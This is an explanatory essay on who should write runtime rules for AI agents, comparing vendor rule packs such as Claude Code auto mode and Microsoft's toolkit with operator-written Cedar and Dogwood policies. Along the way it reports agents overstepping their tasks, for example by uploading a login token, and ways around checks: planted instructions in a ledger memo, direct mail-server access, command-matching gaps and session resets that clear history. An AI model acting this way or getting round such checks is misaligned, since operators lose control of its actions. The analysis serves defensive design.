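# Who should write the runtime rules governing deployed AI agents

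## What runtime rules are and who can write them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task, using tools such as a database query or an email function. A runtime rule is one that software outside the model uses, while the agent works, to decide whether a proposed action may proceed. Four kinds of organisation have a claim to write these rules: the companies that supply agents, the companies that use them, regulators, and the industry bodies that publish standards.

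Suppose a company asks an agent for a report on its customers. The agent reads the customer database, which the task requires, and then tries to email a file to an address outside the company. It has permission for both steps. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) use this pair of actions in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* to argue that the violations companies worry about often lie in a sequence. Reading the database is harmless, and the agent may have good reason to send mail outside every day, but the two steps together may be a leak, which nobody could detect by looking at either one alone.

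A rule based only on the email therefore has to be crude. Blocking all outside mail makes the agent much less useful, while allowing it means the customer list can leak. Scanning the text catches some leaks, such as a social security number, but a summary of confidential material may contain nothing that a filter recognises. The company also can't approve the sequence of steps in advance, because the model picks each step as it goes and may take a different route to the same report tomorrow. Sometimes the sequence runs across two agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm whose advisory agent has seen pending deals and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. This breaches the information barrier between the two sides, even though each agent stays within its own permissions.

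### How a check works

The Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft released in June 2026, sets out the whole procedure in public. (The Agent Control Standard, a vendor-neutral specification that Pillar Security describes, has the same initials and is a separate project.)

In the email case, the model proposes a call to the email tool, with a recipient and a text. The host, which is the program that runs the agent and its tools, intercepts the call before the tool executes. It sends Microsoft's software a snapshot containing the proposed call and any context the rule may need, such as earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data the agent has touched, the user's role and any approval a person has already given. The software puts the snapshot into a standard form, adds the results of any classifiers the company has connected, and passes it to a policy engine, which compares the proposed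 action with the written rules. The engine returns a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate to a person, and the host carries it out.

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* shows developers how to build this check around a small email tool. The rule blocks mail to any address at one outside domain before the tool runs, and lets mail to permitted addresses through. The developer then deliberately breaks the check by pointing it at a nonexistent tool name, and gets a denial. Engineers call this failing closed, meaning the action does not go ahead if the rule is malformed or the engine crashes. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the official documentation, applies the same principle to escalation, so the host must block the action when no approver is available. It also lists a fifth verdict, transform, under which the host alters the action, for instance by redacting part of a message, before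 letting it proceed.

Runtime rules can intercept an agent at eight points: when the session starts, when the user's input arrives, before and after each call to the model, before each tool call, when the tool returns its result, when the final output is released, and when the session ends. A check on a tool's result, for example, can catch hostile instructions in a retrieved document before they reach the model.

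The engine keeps no record of earlier checks. The notes for the software's core, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, make the host responsible for supplying the complete context every time. In the database example, the tutorial's rule is the crude kind, which checks only the recipient. A rule about emailing after a sensitive read works only if the host has recorded the read and put it in the snapshot. If the host leaves it out, the snapshot is still well-formed, so the check runs without error and a rule that allows by default will allow the email. Failing closed doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the check itself breaks.

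An agent that can write and run code can also avoid interception by contacting a mail server directly instead of calling the email tool. Kaptein and colleagues concede that interception works only while the agent stays inside the environment the engine governs. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, adds a second barrier at the network for traffic that bypasses the tools.

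Silverlock also writes the sequence rule differently, so that reading protected data removes some of the agent's capabilities for the rest of the task. In the worked example, an agent that reconciles ledgers fetches a report from a payment processor. Before the report reaches the model, the system closes the routes back to the processor and to its support desk, so the agent can only read two ledgers and post one fixed-format summary. A ledger memo contains planted text that tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries but fails because the route to the support desk is closed. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad version of such a rule will also stop harmless actions. Rules that err on the side of caution usually produce these false blocks, which are verdicts that stop an action that should have gone through.

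Microsoft's specification fixes where a check happens, what information reaches the engine and what the host must do with the answer, but it doesn't determine what the rules contain. The rules can be written in Rego or Cedar, two general policy languages, or in the company's own format. The specification leaves open the question, raised in the launch post, of "who defines those boundaries". Someone still has to decide which domains count as external and whether a customer's name is as sensitive as a card number.

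Microsoft also supplies some rules itself, through a stock library in its code repository. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) announced a short questionnaire in Foundry, the company's platform for building agents, that recommends safeguards to developers who do not know which ones they need. On 24 November, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) still listed guardrails with custom rules, which let customers write their own, as being in private preview.

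### A policy as a function

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a mathematical function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. P is the path so far, which consists of every completed step with its inputs and outputs, and s is the action the agent now proposes. Σ is the organisational state, which holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have touched data on one side of an information barrier. The function returns the probability that s would violate the policy. It has to be deterministic, always giving the same probability for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce a decision.

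One of their example policies covers the email. Each data source has a sensitivity label, and the engine records the highest label the agent has accessed. When the agent tries to send anything outside, the engine scores the attempt by dividing that label by the maximum on the scale. If labels run from 0 to 5 and the customer database is labeled 4, the email scores 0.8, but it would score 0 if the agent had read nothing sensitive.

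When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If the violations are independent, v is the chance that the action breaks at least one policy. The engine compares v with thresholds and lets the action pass, pauses it or blocks it. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, so the engine might well block an action that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their unsolved problems. The problem seems worse when the ten policies come from different authors, each of whom may have tested only their own.

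Somebody also has to choose the thresholds. An engine that blocks everything prevents violations but also prevents any work, so the paper defines the aim as getting the most useful work from all the organisation's agents while keeping the expected number of violations under a budget, B. Neither B nor the sensitivity labels can be derived from the mathematics.

The probabilities are mostly notional so far. To calibrate them, a company would need records of many agent runs in which people had marked the real violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say that such records do not yet exist at the necessary scale. Their paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a firm that makes a policy engine of this kind, and Kyvvu's product uses the scores to indicate severity. Most rules in practice are yes-or-no questions anyway, such as whether a person has approved an action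 or whether the agent has read anything above a certain level. The definition is still useful as a list of the information a check needs.

### How runtime rules differ from other controls

A developer can use the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to tell an agent never to email customer data. That makes a leak less likely, but no mechanism stops the email if the model proposes it anyway. The agent also reads the instruction in the same stream of text as documents and messages, some of which an attacker may have written. Training happens earlier and changes the model itself, but it too only makes behaviors more or less likely. It is also poorly suited to local facts, such as the list of addresses one firm's agent may write to, because thousands of firms share the same model.

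Static access permissions do constrain an agent, since one without permission to send mail can't send any. But a permission normally depends on who the agent is and what type of action it proposes, not on the path that led to it, so Kaptein and colleagues treat it as a special case of their function with most of the inputs left blank. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for the chat service Slack, which is fine for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The distinction is becoming less clear, because Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now offers a language called Dogwood whose rules can take a session's history into account. Standard Cedar rules consider only the current request, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

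An audit comes after the event. It can show that an agent sent the customer list outside the company and help the company write a better rule, but it can't undo the leak. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026), a study of runtime checks for robots, traces the difference between audits and runtime checks to an older distinction in research on multi-agent systems between blocking a forbidden act beforehand and penalising it afterwards. Blocking also fails sometimes. Across 1,000 simulated trials, the study's framework intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions and missed roughly one in 26. If a company rents an agent as a service and the provider exposes only logs, the company can only audit the agent, because it has nowhere to put a check.

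### The four possible authors

A vendor is a company that supplies the model, the agent software or the security product around it. Vendors can write a rule pack, which is a set of runtime rules that they ship and update for many customers, and they often sell the enforcement as well. In *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, Bishop (2026) reported in October on Microsoft features that assess each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, shut it down or require a person to step in.

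An operator, called a deployer in EU law, is an organisation that uses an agent in its own business. In the running example, the operator is the company that owns the customer database.

Regulators are public authorities with the legal power to require a safeguard. Such a requirement is a mandated control, whether the legal text specifies the safeguard's exact content or only the result it must achieve.

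Industry bodies are private or public-private organisations that write standards for many firms. They include OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks; ISO, the international standards organisation; and the PCI Security Standards Council, which the payment card companies founded to set security rules for card data. A firm usually has to follow these standards because a contract or a customer requires it, and sometimes because a law refers to them.

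The categories overlap. Microsoft is a vendor, but it presents the Agent Control Specification as an open industry standard and names IBM, KPMG and the agent-software maker CrewAI among the companies behind it.

### Five jobs in one phrase

Writing the rules for the email example involves at least five tasks. Someone sets the goal, which is that customer data must not leave the company without authority. Someone drafts the rule that once the agent has read sensitive data, it cannot send outside mail without a person's approval. Someone sets the numbers, including the sensitivity level that triggers the rule and how long an approval lasts. Someone approves the rule for use. Someone maintains it, for example by adding a new payroll provider's domain or repairing the rule when a software update renames the email tool.

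Different people can do these jobs. In an example from *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026), a purchasing agent must get human approval for any order above 5,000 euros. The goal of accountable spending might come from an ISO standard or from NIST, the US standards agency, both of which supply intent and leave the executable rule to others. Koch treats the 5,000-euro threshold as the organisation's own choice. Koch would also require every control to have a named accountable owner, which becomes awkward when three organisations have contributed to the same rule.

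Different people can also draft a rule and set its numbers. Kaptein and colleagues recommend a library of templates, in which a programmer writes the general form once (for example, "this type of action needs approval for agents in that risk class") and a compliance officer fills in the blanks. A vendor could write the template and an operator could fill it in. As part of approving a new rule, they suggest first running it in a mode that records its verdicts without enforcing them, so that the company can see what it would have blocked. The log should also record which version of each rule was in force at every step.

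In Silverlock's design, software looks for permissions that many successful runs never used, or for denials that repeatedly coincide with failed work, and proposes a change to the policy. The policy's owner decides whether to accept the change, which applies only to future tasks. Human review matters because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. A single operator may also divide the work between departments. In Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, developers configure an agent's guardrails, while administrators define and assign policies across the organisation.

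Four tests determine which author suits which job. The first is knowledge, meaning whether the author understands the tools, the data and the business well enough to stop the harmful email without many false blocks. The second is accountability, meaning whether the people affected by a bad rule can find out who wrote it, get reasons and have it changed. The third is resistance to capture, in which a party with a stake in the rule steers its writer away from the rule's stated purpose and towards that party's interests. A vendor that sells the recommended safeguard has such a stake, and so does an operator that would prefer fewer interruptions. The fourth is liability, meaning who bears the financial loss if the customer list gets out, which may not be whoever wrote the rule that let the email through.

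## The case for rules written by vendors

The strongest argument for vendors is their knowledge. A company with one purchasing agent may meet a new attack once or never, but a vendor that supplies the same agent to thousands of companies can spot the attack at one of them and write a rule that protects the rest. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's monitoring service, since May. That figure counts agents rather than attacks, but no single operator has nearly as wide a view.

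Vendors can also act quickly on what they learn. Cloudflare, which runs a firewall for its customers' websites, handled 476 changes to its standard firewall rules over 60 days in 2019, or about one every three hours. Few operators could keep up that pace alone.

A vendor that trains the model can also see the model's failures before customers do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of such failures. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster. In another, an agent tried to restructure a live database. Both agents went further than the user wanted while trying to finish a task, with no attacker involved. A company that thinks of security as keeping intruders out might not write a rule against that.

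Some operators would write no rules at all. "Optional security tends to go unadopted" is one of the lessons in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. When Microsoft launched the Agent Control Specification, it described customers whose teams each wrote their own checks, in prompts and application code where a security department could hardly find them. A vendor's defaults help in both situations because they apply before the operator does anything.

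### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its standard mode, it asks permission first. Developers approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and after enough approvals they stop reading the requests. Some turn the prompts off altogether, and Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 mainly for them.

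In an example Anthropic adapted from its own log, a developer types "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the company's shared server and issues a command to delete them. The system first applies fixed rules, which let the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where the developer can review and undo the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands like this deletion, go to a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether the action may run.

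The classifier receives only the developer's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes the agent's own messages so that they can't influence the classifier's decision about the deletion. It also removes tool results, because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that developers had plainly asked for. In this case, the classifier blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the loss would be permanent, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

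Each check has up to two stages. A quick yes-or-no pass errs towards blocking, and a slower pass reasons through whatever the quick one flagged. Anthropic ran the system on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second pass let through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. On 52 real cases of overstepping, the full system missed 17%, against 6.6% for the quick pass alone. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

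The 17 percent miss rate comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The classifier was also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since released better models. The kind of error is more informative than the rate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely worded request as consent. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running agents without checks and "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

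At launch the default list had more than twenty block rules, written in plain English. The programmer Willison (2026) published some of them on the day of release in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. One, labelled "Git Destructive", covers "Force pushing (git push --force), deleting remote branches, or rewriting remote history", all of which can destroy colleagues' work. Another covers "Deleting or mass modifying files on cloud storage". A third forbade "Pushing directly to main, master, or the repository's default branch", because this skips the usual review by a colleague. The list of exceptions includes "Installing packages that are already declared in the repo's manifest files", but not packages the agent picks itself.

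Anthropic has since dropped the general block on pushing to the default branch in auto mode, although the classifier still checks the content for things like passwords. Customers who use the built-in list get such changes with new releases, so a company that had relied on this block lost it without changing anything. Anthropic tells customers who want a person to approve each push to add their own rule. It warns that a simple rule matching commands that begin with "git push" misses the same command when an option comes between "git" and "push".

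### Adding an operator's own rules

By default, the classifier treats only the agent's working folder and the online copies of that project as trusted, and every other destination as a possible leak. An operator can add its own code hosts, storage and internal domains to the trusted list. It can also name the databases that hold personal data and who may receive that data, which is roughly what the company with the customer list needs. Operators write these entries in plain sentences, and Anthropic advises describing the systems as they would to a new engineer.

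The operator can also add three kinds of rule: hard blocks, soft blocks and exceptions. A hard block applies whatever the user says. A soft block is lifted by a listed exception or by a user asking for that exact action, so "force-push this branch" lifts a block on force-pushing but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A company can set rules centrally, and its developers can add to them but can't delete them. However, a developer's exception can cancel a company's soft block, so Anthropic advises companies to put anything that must never happen in a separate list of denied commands, which the software checks before it consults the classifier. Claude Code also ignores auto mode settings stored inside a project, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions.

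After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the decision. Under the limits Anthropic described at launch, the agent stops and a person steps in after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process instead. Developers can review recent denials, see which rule caused each one and let the agent retry. If nobody has described the company's systems yet, Claude Code offers after several denials to draft the entries from the project's files and recent commands. The vendor's model then writes the first version of the operator's part of the rules, which the developer must accept or discard as a whole.

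### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Anthropic writes rules for its own agent, while Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as open-source software in April 2026, is meant for agents built on almost any framework, including those of competitors. The toolkit's policy engine uses fixed rules rather than a language model, and Microsoft says each check adds less than a tenth of a millisecond in 99% of cases. The Agent Control Specification is a later addition.

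The toolkit also comes with rule packs. The *Production Policy Library* in its code repository offers five, sorted by sector and risk:

| Policy | Intended for | Risk level | Default verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Start-ups, internal tools | Low | Allow |
| Enterprise | General business, online software | Medium | Deny |
| Healthcare | Firms under HIPAA, the US health privacy law | High | Deny |
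| Financial | Firms under SOX, the US law on company accounts, or the payment card rules | High | Deny |
| Strict | Defence, critical infrastructure | Maximum | Deny |

The default verdict applies when no rule covers the action. Under the minimal policy, the email with the customer list is sent unless a rule forbids it, while the other four policies require a rule that permits it. The operator sets this default by choosing a policy file, and that choice probably matters more than most of the individual rules. Other templates in the repository are named after laws. The HIPAA template blocks protected health information, and the SOX template requires approval from two people.

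The rules can be very simple. A sample policy in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, part of the documentation for the Strands Agents framework, allows the actions "search" and "read_file" and denies "delete_file". Microsoft's own examples go further. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes a demonstration loan officer agent with tools for checking credit scores, looking up rates and approving small loans. The guard around the agent permits only the first two. Another example limits a group of agents to a combined 100 calls a minute. Three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls, a total of 105, so the engine slows them down. An operator that tested each agent separately could easily miss that their combined calls exceed the limit.

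Microsoft links its toolkit to regulation through a compliance package. At launch, the company listed mappings to the EU AI Act, HIPAA and SOC 2, an audit standard for service companies. Microsoft's *Agent Compliance* adds GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and SOX, and describes a function that grades an installation from A to F. Microsoft also pairs each of OWASP's ten main risks for agents with a component, such as a kill switch for rogue agents. Its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* rates the toolkit against 19 parts of the US standards agency's framework, marking each part as fully addressed, partially addressed or a gap.

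A mapping like this can save a compliance officer weeks of work, but it only matches features to requirements, and a customer can install a feature and still break the law. Microsoft's disclaimer under Siddique's post says that the post's policy files are illustrative and not intended for production, and that the toolkit doesn't guarantee compliance with any regulation. But the library has "production" in its title and describes its policies as ready to use, and a busy operator will probably read the title before the disclaimer.

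### The promised move to a foundation

Microsoft itself said in its launch post that "agent governance is too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and that it aimed to move the toolkit to a foundation, where a wider community would govern it.

This does not appear to have happened by early December 2026. The toolkit's team applied on 2 March to LF AI & Data, a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI projects, but the *LF AI & Data Foundation — Sandbox Project Proposal* (2026) was still awaiting review in April. In June the toolkit was not on the list of approved projects kept by OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, and Microsoft still described it as its own signed software. The toolkit was also not among the ten projects that AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, hosted in December.

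Other vendors have managed such a transfer. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba each gave the foundation a project in October. Microsoft's delay could equally be due to a slow review or to reluctance. The security firm Socket points out that Microsoft has a commercial stake in agents and will steer the move either way. Meanwhile, the open licence gives users some protection because anyone can copy the toolkit and change the rules, but Microsoft still decides what goes into the official version.

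### What a vendor can't know

The usual objection to rules written by vendors is that vendors don't know the customer's business. Anthropic can't tell from outside whether a storage bucket belongs to the customer or to a stranger, or whether "prod-test" is a live system, so its defaults are cautious. Auto mode may therefore block a developer's upload to the customer's own storage.

Vendors reply that customers can customise the rules. Anthropic says that adding the company's code host and main internal services clears up the most common false blocks. This is plausible, since any engineering team could write such short lists. Similarly, *Govern your AI fleet with confidence on Microsoft Foundry* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how a customer's central platform team can choose the permitted models, tools and network destinations.

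This answer works well for a company that has such a team, but less well for the operators who would otherwise write no rules, because they are also the least likely to customise. The more an operator has to fill in, the less the vendor can be called the author. An outside assessment, Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, advises companies to settle who owns the policy files before they adopt the software, and predicts that most teams will find this harder than running the engine. The 0.4% rate of false blocks may also make auto mode look slightly better than it is, since it comes from Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic knows its own systems better than anyone else's.

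Customisation also does little about a gap that nobody has noticed. On the morning auto mode came out, attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a Python package. Willison pointed out that the default exception for declared packages would have let an agent install the compromised release in any project that declared LiteLLM without fixing its exact version. Every customer on the defaults had the same gap, and anyone can print the default rules and look for more. Willison also distrusts checks by a language model in principle, since the same action may pass one day and fail the next. He prefers a sandbox that limits files and network connections by fixed rules. The toolkit's engine avoids that inconsistency, though it can only handle what its rules describe in advance. Auto mode's list of denied commands is a partial remedy, but the operator has to write it.

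### When one bad update reaches everyone

The speed that lets a vendor protect all its customers within an hour also lets it break all of their systems that quickly. This has happened to security companies more than once, and in the two best-known cases a routine rule update caused the failure.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company sent out a small file of new rules for detecting suspicious behaviour. Rules of this type had 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm before because earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, but one of the new rules needed the actual value. Falcon looked for it in memory beyond the end of the list, and because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's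 checking software had passed the file because it was designed for 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed machines could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair each one by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled thousands of flights, later sued.

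Many customers had believed they were protected against this because CrowdStrike let them stay a version or two behind on the Falcon program, but the rule files went to everyone at once. The company has since corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also now releases rule files in stages, starting with its own machines, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

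Cloudflare's shorter failure came five years earlier, on 2 July 2019, when an engineer released a firewall rule meant to catch malicious scripts in web traffic. The rule contained a badly written search pattern that made the software try a huge number of ways to divide up the text. In Cloudflare's simplified example, the pattern takes 23 steps to match "x=x" and 555 steps when twenty x's follow the equals sign. Within minutes, the rule was using all the processing power available for web traffic on Cloudflare's servers worldwide. Visitors to customers' sites got error pages for 27 minutes, and Cloudflare's traffic fell by as much as 82%.

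The engineer had released the rule in a trial mode that recorded matches without blocking anything. Kaptein and colleagues recommend the same precaution for agent rules, and it catches false blocks. But the engine still has to run a rule in trial mode, so a trial everywhere at once gives no protection from a rule that overwhelms the engine. To end the outage, Cloudflare switched off its standard firewall rules worldwide for about 45 minutes.

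Cloudflare released its ordinary software in stages, starting with a few locations, but its firewall rules had skipped those stages so that the company could respond to new attacks within seconds. Afterwards it restored a limit on processor use that someone had removed by mistake, inspected all 3,868 of its standard rules, and switched to pattern-matching software whose processor use can't grow out of control in the same way. It also began releasing rules in stages, while keeping a faster process for emergencies.

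These measures help, but a company has to apply them to every route by which a change can reach its servers. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare turned off a firewall testing tool through a different system that still sent changes to all its servers within seconds. The change exposed an old bug, and customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic had errors for about 25 minutes.

A faulty rule pack for agents would probably do less damage than CrowdStrike's file, because a policy engine doesn't normally run in the core of the operating system. If the engine fails closed, as Microsoft recommends, the agents would stop while the computers kept working. That would still be serious for a company that has handed its payments or customer service to agents, and all the vendor's other customers would lose their agents at the same time.

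Staged release reduces this risk, but customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack. Letting customers hold back updates has the same drawback. Rubinlake advises users of Microsoft's toolkit to fix the exact version they run. In auto mode, an operator can copy Anthropic's list into its own settings and leave out the marker that brings in the built-in rules. A company that copied the block list in March would still block pushes to the default branch, but it would have to find and add any later improvements itself.

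## The case for rules written by operators

When a company writes the rules for its own agents, a mistake in those rules doesn't spread to other companies. If a retailer sets its refund limit too low, its agents stop paying refunds, but agents at airlines and hospitals are unaffected.

The better argument for operators is that they know the facts the rules depend on. How much a shop's agent may refund without asking depends on what the shop sells, what it has promised in its contracts, how much fraud it sees and how much money it can afford to lose. Outsiders can't see most of this, and some of it changes from month to month. The operator also chose to use an agent instead of leaving the work to its staff, so it is reasonable to expect the operator to decide what the agent may do. Customers complaining about a refused refund will go to the shop anyway, and probably won't know which company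 made the model.

Operators can also act quickly. If a new kind of refund fraud turns up in the morning, the shop can lower its refund limit by lunchtime, without waiting for a vendor to check whether the change suits thousands of other customers. On Amazon's service, a changed rule takes effect within a few seconds, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*.

With that service, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS runs the policy engine and a gateway that intercepts the agent's tool calls, and the operator sets the rules for which calls may pass. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release on 3 March and stressed that security and compliance teams can set rules without touching the agent's code. Staff who know a company's refund policy, for example, can therefore write the rules for it without waiting for a programmer.

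### A refund rule in Cedar

Operators can write these rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. The standard example comes from AWS's *Policy Overview*, here with the gateway's long address shortened and a comment added to each line:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,  // who is asking
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",  // for what
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"  // by which route
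)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&  // the login names someone
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&  // it names this agent
  context.input.amount < 500  // the sum is small enough
};
```

The word `permit` means this rule allows requests, and the next three lines limit which ones. The principal, meaning whoever makes the request, must have logged in through OAuth, a common login standard. The action must be the refund tool's function for processing a refund, and the request must come through one particular gateway. The three conditions after `when` are joined by `&&`, so all of them must hold. The login must include a username, the username must be "refund-agent", and the amount must be below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 does not qualify.

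In AWS's worked example, the agent asks to refund $450 on order 12345. The gateway reads the username from the login token and the amount from the tool call, every condition holds, and the refund goes through. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out, about a similar rule, that the model can't alter the login token. The model does choose the amount, so an attacker who has fooled it can request any sum, but the engine will still refuse any refund of $500 or more.

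It refuses because AgentCore, like most of the policies in Microsoft's library, denies by default, and no rule here permits a $600 refund. This default suits an operator who is likely to forget a rule, because a tool without one doesn't work and somebody complains. If the default were to allow, the tool would work without limits and perhaps nobody would notice. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny.

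Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which always override permits. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A $450 refund on a four-month-old order matches both a permit and this forbid, so the engine denies it, whichever rule it reads first. This lets a compliance team add a ban without finding every permission that other teams have written. But a broad ban can unintentionally cancel a permission. In another AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the permission never has any effect.

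Brooker (2026), who works on agent safety at AWS, explains in *Agent Safety is a Box* why exact limits of this kind appeal to engineers. He imagines a rule that caps each refund at the purchase price and allows one refund per order. The company could then work out the most it stands to lose, whatever an attacker gets the model to do. The $500 rule, which his post also prints, enforces neither limit, so an agent could refund $499 on a $20 order and then do it again. The tool call in AWS's example contains an order number and an amount but no purchase price, and Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones.

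### Testing a rule on real traffic

AgentCore's log-only mode offers the kind of trial run that Kaptein and colleagues recommend for new rules. Its most useful metric is decision flips, AWS's term for the number of requests whose outcome would have changed if the rule had been active.

Suppose the shop wants to lower its limit to $200. It first adds a log-only rule that forbids refunds of $200 or more. If the rule would have stopped forty refunds a day, most of them for customers returning winter coats, the limit is too low for this shop. For rules that depend on a classifier's score, AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of traffic before choosing the threshold. The operator then switches the rule to active, and can later return it to log-only without deleting it.

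This is better evidence than a vendor can offer. Anthropic's 0.4% false-block rate came from its own staff's sessions, while the shop is measuring its own customers. But decision flips mostly show whether a rule is too strict. AWS treats a long run of zeros as a sign that the operator can safely enforce the rule, because it won't block current traffic. A rule too loose to catch anything would also produce zeros.

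### Rules about sequences in Dogwood

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds the agent's earlier actions to what a rule can check. Every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a retail bank whose agent refunds disputed charges. For any refund above $500, the bank requires a supervisor to have approved that charge no more than half an hour earlier. With comments added, its rule looks like this:

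```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",  // the refund tool
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }  // large refunds only
unless temporal {  // with one exception
  formerly within 30m  // in the past half hour
    AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{  // an answer came back
      input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id,  // about the same charge
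      output.approved: true  // and it was yes
    }
};
```

The first part forbids the refund tool for amounts above $500. The words `unless temporal` introduce an exception that depends on history. The engine searches the last 30 minutes for a `response` from the approval tool. A `response` means the tool finished and returned an answer, so asking for approval isn't enough. The `charge_id` line requires the approval to concern the same charge, and the last condition requires the answer to have been yes. AWS's reference documentation, *Authoring temporal policies*, also requires every such condition to include a field that ties the earlier event to the same gateway, but the bank example leaves that field out.

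This rule is a forbid, so it can only take permissions away. The bank needs a separate rule that permits refunds, and another that permits use of the approval tool. Without the second, the engine would deny every request for approval, and no large refund could go through. If the bank's only refund permission were the Cedar rule above, an approved $600 refund would still fail.

The approval also names a charge but no amount. Unless the refund tool has its own check, one approval could cover several refunds on the same charge within the half hour, or a bigger refund than the supervisor intended. AWS's documentation includes a pattern that prevents repeat refunds by accepting an approval only if no payment has gone through since. Whether the bank needs this pattern depends on how its supervisors use the approval tool, which the bank knows and AWS doesn't.

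Dogwood can also keep running totals. In one AWS example, a rule forbids any transfer that would bring the total within five minutes to 3,000. When an agent makes transfers of 1,000 each, the first two go through and the engine stops the third.

The email with the customer list needs a similar rule: the operator would forbid the outside email tool whenever the session's history contains a completed read of the customer database. AWS has since built Dogwood into Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that run on a developer's own computer. Zorz (2026), in *Strands Box*, describes a rule that blocks outgoing web requests after an agent has read a file from a customer-data folder. The rule works whether the agent read the file with a shell command or a Python script, because every checkpoint in the sandbox writes to one shared history. But the operator has to route reads through those checkpoints.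 If the agent has direct access to the folder, its reads aren't recorded in the history and the rule never applies. Strands Box is still a developer preview and runs only on recent Macs.

### Limits of Dogwood

Anyone can download Dogwood's reference interpreter, the program that shows how the language works, but AWS offers it for exploring and testing and tells companies not to use it for live authorisation. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, a company would have to add trusted timestamps, proof that recorded events are genuine, durable storage, and a guarantee that one customer's history never reaches another. Few operators will build all that, so most who want such rules will probably rent AWS's hosted version and depend on a vendor even though they write the rules themselves.

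AWS's hosted version allows 25 history-based rules per engine, and each condition can search back no more than 24 hours. Each session has its own history, which starts empty, and the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller who controls the identifier can reset a rate limit by starting a new session, and the email rule seems to have the same weakness. In the new session, the agent may still have the customer list in its notes, but the engine has no record that the agent read the database.

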